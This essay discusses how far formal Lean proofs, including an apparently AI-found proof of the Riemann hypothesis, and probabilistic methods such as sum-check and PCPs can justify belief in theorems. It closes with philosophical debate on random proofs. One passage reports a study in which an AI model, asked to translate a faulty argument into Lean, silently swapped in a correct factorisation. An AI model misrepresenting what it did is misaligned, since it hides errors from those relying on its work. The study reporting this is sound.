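No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A two-line version of Fermat's last theorem that looks correct is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a whole number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

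A successful proof thus shows that the formal statement is true, but that statement may still be weaker than the intended theorem. Buzzard points out that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that a machine can never fully close this gap. A program can compare two formal statements, but someone must first have judged that one of them expresses the informal question. In an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, they found that the proofs were 379 times as long as the statements. The statements still used 218 custom definitions, and a reader had to compare each of these with the standard meaning.

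The argument shows that human judgement is needed at some point, but machines can still supply evidence about what a statement means. In October 2026 there was a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He thought the best evidence that those definitions were correct was that the proof succeeded, because a list with the wrong groups would probably have made the theorem false.

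Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't reduce the risk that the theorem was misstated. Suppose a reader puts that risk at 1 in 1,000, and the risk that any one kernel wrongly accepted the proof at 1 in 1,000 too. With one kernel, the total risk is about 1 in 500. With three kernels that fail independently, the risk that all three wrongly accepted the proof is 1 in a billion, but the total is still about 1 in 1,000.

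### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that every input at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

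A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge could not have tailored it to the proof. The communities put this statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

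Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Their agreement is good evidence against hardware faults and false reports, but a shared error in Lean could have affected all of them. Such an error is less of a concern because independent checkers written in several programming languages accepted the exported proof, as did the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent kernel called nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, so one company's AI helped both to find the proof and to check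 it. But he published the scripts, and other people reached the same conclusion.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked this version too, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The shorter proof reworks the original, so it is not an independent argument for the theorem. Its main value to a doubtful reader is that many more people can check it on their own computers.

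Given a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis is true as long as Lean's axioms are consistent, even if the axioms are not all true. Mathematicians have long known that if the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could show it. One could turn that calculation into a second Lean proof, which would contradict the first, so Lean's axioms would be inconsistent.

Most people who believe the theorem have not run any of these programs. They rely on mathematicians who say they have, so Hardwig's questions about honesty and competence still apply. But the mathematicians' reports are unusually easy to test, because doing so requires a large computer and some knowledge of Lean, but not mastery of modern number theory.

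### Confidence without understanding

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to that proof, also written with AI models. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims and proves none of them outright. A reader who had only the guide would have reason to doubt that the hypothesis follows from the axioms, but the Lean proof leaves almost no reason to doubt it.

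On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and according to Torres, Brian Conrad had already spent months reading the draft. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note that readers using AI models had found problems. Although people could read Masullo's proof, they had less reason to rely on it than on the Lean proof, which they couldn't read.

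De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a Lean file satisfies, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that mathematicians can understand and use. They argue that a real solution to a mathematical problem needs both. They may be right about the aims of mathematics, but a proof in the logical sense is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the axioms entail the theorem.

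A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an AI model a faulty argument for the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model was supposed to translate the argument into Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof.

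### The Jacobian counterexample

Another result from 2026, about the Jacobian conjecture, requires far less trust. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than 0, the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture says that it must then be reversible as a whole.

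On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map takes (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A routine calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map takes both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For example, the third coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification".

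Finding the map was much harder. The determinant is constant only if 1,329 coefficients are zero, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

Yudkowsky's claim that a good argument makes its author's reputation irrelevant is nearly true here. A reader who has checked the determinant and the two points has little reason to care whether the map came from a mathematician, an AI model or a lucky guess. The reader could still slip in the algebra, but other people can easily repeat the calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the map with another proof assistant, Isabelle, and is dated the day of the announcement.

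Checking that the map refutes the Jacobian conjecture doesn't explain why such a map exists. Tao reconstructed it from the multiplication of simple polynomials, but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one crucial step. One example was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, but no list of examples could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because it makes a claim about infinitely many zeros.

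## Testing an authority without reading the proof

One assignment of truth values can refute an entailment in propositional logic, but nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof that an entailment holds. Even so, someone who can question a party with more computing power can become almost certain that A entails B, without trusting that party or following a proof.

Computer scientists call this method an interactive proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced it in the mid-1980s, as did László Babai independently. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes the two parties. The checker has limited time but can choose random numbers. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. They exchange messages, and the checker then accepts or rejects the claim. The method has to meet two conditions:

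- If the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the checker accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If the claim is false, the checker accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

The exact fractions don't matter, because the checker can repeat the conversation many times and go with the majority. The soundness error is the largest chance that the checker accepts a false claim. According to slides from the National Technical University of Athens, requiring a soundness error of zero would remove the advantage over ordinary proofs. If no random numbers could lead the checker to accept a false claim, the prover could write down one successful conversation, and that text would be an ordinary short proof.

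### Turning an entailment into a sum

A entails B exactly when no assignment of true or false to the basic statements makes "A and not B" true. The checker first turns this formula into a polynomial, a step that MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 26* (2020) calls arithmetization. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not p" becomes 1 − p, "p and q" becomes pq, and "p or q" becomes p + q − pq. The polynomial then equals 1 on each assignment that makes the formula true and 0 on every other assignment. Its sum over all assignments is the number that make the formula true, so A entails B if the sum is 0.

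With 100 basic statements, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many for the checker to add up. Checking a few random rows would be almost useless, because there might be only one counterexample. The sum-check protocol avoids this problem by using values other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a lie about a single row changes the result almost everywhere.

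The parties calculate modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. The prime must be larger than the number of assignments, or a count equal to the prime would look like 0. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the technique, with the same precaution, to count the ways of pairing N boys with N girls. Others soon adapted it to count satisfying assignments.

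The protocol removes one variable per round:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable, supposedly the result of adding up the original over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
2. The checker makes sure that its degree is not too high and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum.
3. The checker picks a random number for the first variable. The value of the prover's polynomial at that number becomes the new claimed sum.
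4. They do the same for each remaining variable. The checker then evaluates the original polynomial at the random numbers and compares the result with the prover's last value.

### A true claim and a false one

Let A be "x and y" and B be "x". "A and not B" becomes the polynomial xy(1 − x), and the prover claims that its sum is 0 modulo 101. Adding the cases y = 0 and y = 1 gives the first message:

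X(1 − X)

This is 0 at both 0 and 1, so it matches the claim. The checker picks 5. Since 5 × (1 − 5) is −20, which is 81 modulo 101, the new claimed sum is 81. With x fixed at 5, the second message is

81Y

Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 81, as they should. The checker picks 7, and 81 × 7 is 567, which is 62 modulo 101. Evaluating the original polynomial gives 5 × 7 × (1 − 5), or −140, which is also 62 modulo 101, so the checker accepts.

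Now let A be "x" and B be "y". This entailment fails when x is true and y is false, so the polynomial x(1 − y) has a sum of 1. A dishonest prover claims that the sum is 0. The honest first message would be X, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would give the lie away. The prover therefore sends something else, such as

1 − 2X

whose values, 1 and −1, add up to 0. The checker picks 5, where this polynomial gives −9, or 92. The true value is 5. The prover now has to defend the number 92, and sends 92(1 − Y) in place of the true 5(1 − Y). The checker picks 7. The prover's polynomial gives 54 there, while the original gives 71, so the checker rejects the claim.

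The prover could pass only if the checker happened to pick the right number. X and 1 − 2X agree only at 34, because 3 × 34 is 102, which is 1 modulo 101. If the checker had picked 34, the prover could have answered honestly from then on and passed. In the second round, only 1 would have worked. Each round gave the prover at most 1 chance in 101, so its total chance of passing was at most 2/101, or about 0.02.

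Katz notes in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the possible random numbers in each round let a cheat go undetected. The soundness error is at most the sum of the degrees in each variable, divided by the prime. For xy(1 − x), which has degree 2 in x and 1 in y, the limit with the prime 101 is 3/101, or about 0.03.

A larger prime makes the chance of error tiny. Suppose "A and not B" has 100 basic statements and 400 clauses of three alternatives each. The degrees add up to at most 1,200, and the checker needs only 100 rounds. With a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, a false claim passes with probability below 1 in 10²⁶.

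With the direct method, the prover has to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ terms, which no existing computer could do. MIT also describes a later protocol by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum that avoids this for calculations with relatively few successive layers. In that protocol, the prover needs only moderately longer to prove a calculation correct than to do it, and checking it takes much less time. Such a protocol can test an answer that a real machine has worked out, but it doesn't help the machine find the answer.

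### From soundness error to credence

Suppose the checker starts with a credence of q that A entails B, and that true claims always pass. A false claim passes with probability at most s. By Bayes' theorem, the credence after a pass is at least

q / (q + (1 − q) × s)

With s = 0.03, passing the test raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.97, but a credence of 0.01 to only 0.25. A soundness error of 3% therefore does not make every claim that passes 97% likely to be true. Someone who tested a hundred claims, only one of them true, would expect about three false claims to pass as well. Passing repeated tests with new random numbers quickly raises even a low credence.

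| Credence before | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.99997 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The checker is in a much better position than someone relying on a mathematician, whose error rate has to be estimated from a track record. The soundness error follows from a theorem about polynomials and holds for every prover, however clever or dishonest. Repeated passes count as separate evidence even when the same prover answers every time, because the checker supplies the randomness.

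Rejection is harder to interpret than acceptance. In an example from MIT, the prover makes a true claim about a sum, answers the first round honestly and lies in the second. The checker catches the lie and rejects the true claim. A failed test shows that the prover answered wrongly, but it refutes the entailment only if the prover was able and willing to answer correctly.

Under the ordinary probability axioms, q would already be 1 if A entails B, and the probability of passing given that the entailment fails would be undefined. Easwaran (2009) makes this point about random tests in mathematics in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, and turns to Garber's atomic sentences or Gaifman's limited sets of sentences to avoid the problem. Neither seems to him to be the final answer, but either one allows the update.

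### What a checker can skip

Computer scientists used to think that interactive proofs could do little more than ordinary ones, and in particular could not handle propositional entailment in general. Lund and colleagues overturned this belief with a result that Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22* dates to 13 December 1989. Adi Shamir extended the result thirteen days later. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that the claims a checker can verify by interactive proof in a reasonable time are exactly those that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

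Lyuu (2006) explains such problems as games. Two players take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false, one trying to make the formula true and the other false. Whether the first player can always win depends on every possible reply to every move. A checker who could never search all those lines of play can question a prover who has, and become nearly certain that a winning strategy exists.

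The theorem also helps with the student of 1990. A prover could convince the student that no proof of a given statement from the axioms is shorter than, say, a million symbols. An ordinary demonstration of this might have to go through every text shorter than that. Interactive proofs still can't settle every question of entailment in first-order logic, because no mechanical method can.

Under the PCP theorem (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), an author can rewrite an ordinary proof in a longer, highly redundant form. ZKProof's *Information Theoretic Proof Systems Part II* (2020) explains that a checker then needs to read only a constant number of bits, in randomly chosen places, however long the proof is. If the claim is false, the checker will reject any purported proof with at least some fixed probability. If that probability is 1/2, twenty independent readings reduce the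 chance of accepting a false claim to at most about one in a million. In principle, a checker could test a proof as long as the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, but would still have to read the statement.

The text must not change after the checker has chosen where to look. Cryptographers can ensure this by having the author first publish a short digital fingerprint of the whole text. This adds the assumption that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint.

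A checker can even become convinced that someone has a proof, and so have excellent grounds for believing the theorem, while learning nothing about how the proof works or why the theorem is true. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes a procedure for this that gives "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain) evidence".

### Whether such evidence counts as proof

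Mathematicians use random tests but do not normally publish the results as theorems. The philosopher Don Fallis has argued since 1997 that they have no good epistemic reason for this. The main example in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis 2002) is Michael Rabin's test for whether a number n is prime. If n is not prime, more than three-quarters of the numbers below it are "witnesses", which have an easily checked property that proves n is not prime. Someone who picks 20 of these lower numbers at random and finds no witness can conclude that n is prime, because the chance of this happening if n were not prime is less than one in a trillion.

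The traditional method is to divide n by every number up to its square root. This cannot go wrong if done correctly, but Fallis argues that a random test can be more reliable in practice because it requires fewer calculations. A random test also has more than one chance to show that n is composite. Suppose n is the product of two large primes, and each division or witness test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip. Only one of the divisions can show that n is composite, so the traditional method misses it about once in 1,000 times. Rabin's test gives the wrong answer only if all 20 picks fail, which happens about once in a trillion times even with these slips, if they are independent.

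A wish for understanding can't justify the rejection either, because a long list of divisions also explains nothing. Mathematicians might dislike being wrong through bad luck alone, but it is unclear why that should be worse than being wrong through a slip, especially if it happens less often. Fallis concludes that no goal anyone had suggested satisfactorily explains the rejection.

Easwaran answers that mathematics is a shared activity, and that random tests, unlike ordinary proofs, are not transferable to a reader who doesn't trust the author. If an author publishes 20 numbers that are not witnesses, the reader has to trust that the author picked them at random. A number that isn't prime can have many non-witnesses, and a dishonest author could list only those. A standard list fixed in advance would not solve the problem, because the author could look for an n that isn't prime but has no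 witnesses on the list.

The same is true of sum-check. In the false example, a record of a conversation in which the checker picked 34 would pass every test. *More on conclusiveness of proofs* (Fallis, 1997) quotes an exchange in which Randy Pollack had raised the objection: "I must watch you flip the coins."

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can choose their own random numbers. An author can state that a number is prime and invite readers to run Rabin's test until they are satisfied. The numbers the author happened to use are a historical detail, not part of the mathematics. Easwaran had anticipated this reply and objected that each reader would then have a different series of steps. But readers of ordinary proofs also fill in gaps differently. In Jackson's example, some readers will check that 3/10 is less than 4/13 by cross-multiplying and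 others by comparing decimals.

Jackson's reply works for primality tests, which anyone can run alone, but less well for sum-check, where each new reader needs access to the prover. A probabilistically checkable proof avoids this problem because the author can publish the whole text and every reader can choose where to look. Whether random evidence is transferable therefore depends on the test. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis (2011) accepts that shared goals matter but denies that transferability explains why mathematicians completely reject random tests.

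Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, objects on different grounds. The balls in an urn are either all white or more than three-quarters black. You draw 20 balls, replacing each one, and all are white. If you now *know* that every ball is white, you also know that the next one won't be black. But most philosophers deny that anyone can know a lottery ticket will lose merely because the odds are long, and Hamami thinks the two cases are alike.

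If Hamami is right, passing a random test never gives knowledge. That would matter for Dogramaci's rule that people must be certain of whatever their evidence puts them in a position to know. It makes no difference to someone deciding how confident to be, because their credence can be 0.999999 whether or not they also count as knowing.

### What the checker still has to assume

The checker's numbers must be unpredictable to the prover, because a prover who knew that the first number would be 34 could pass off the false entailment every time. Fallis points out that computers usually get their "random" numbers from a fixed calculation, and that even for physical processes such as radioactive decay, our reasons for thinking them random come from science. Easwaran replies that it is enough for the mathematician to have no reason to expect one number more than another. That may be enough for testing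 whether a number is prime, since the number being tested stays the same whichever numbers are chosen, but a prover who has worked out how the checker's computer generates its numbers could still cheat.

The checker's arithmetic must also be correct. A participant in the forum discussion *Epistemology and the Philosophy of Mathematics* observed that repeating a test protects only against bad luck, not against a systematic fault. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checking program has an error that makes it accept everything. Someone who began with a credence of 0.01 can then never rise above about 0.91, however often the claim passes. A second program written by someone else would help more than another thousand runs of the first. The theorem behind the test could also be wrong. Verified zkEVM's *Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean* describes a project that is reducing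 that risk by having a proof assistant check results of this kind.

Finally, someone has to state the claim as a formula. Suppose a menu offers "soup or salad", and a diner wants to know whether this entails that they can't have both. If "or" allows both, it becomes the polynomial x + y − xy, and the entailment fails. If "or" means exactly one, it becomes x + y − 2xy, and the entailment holds. A prover could honestly pass every round using the "exactly one" polynomial, and no number of random questions would show that the restaurant meant to allow both.
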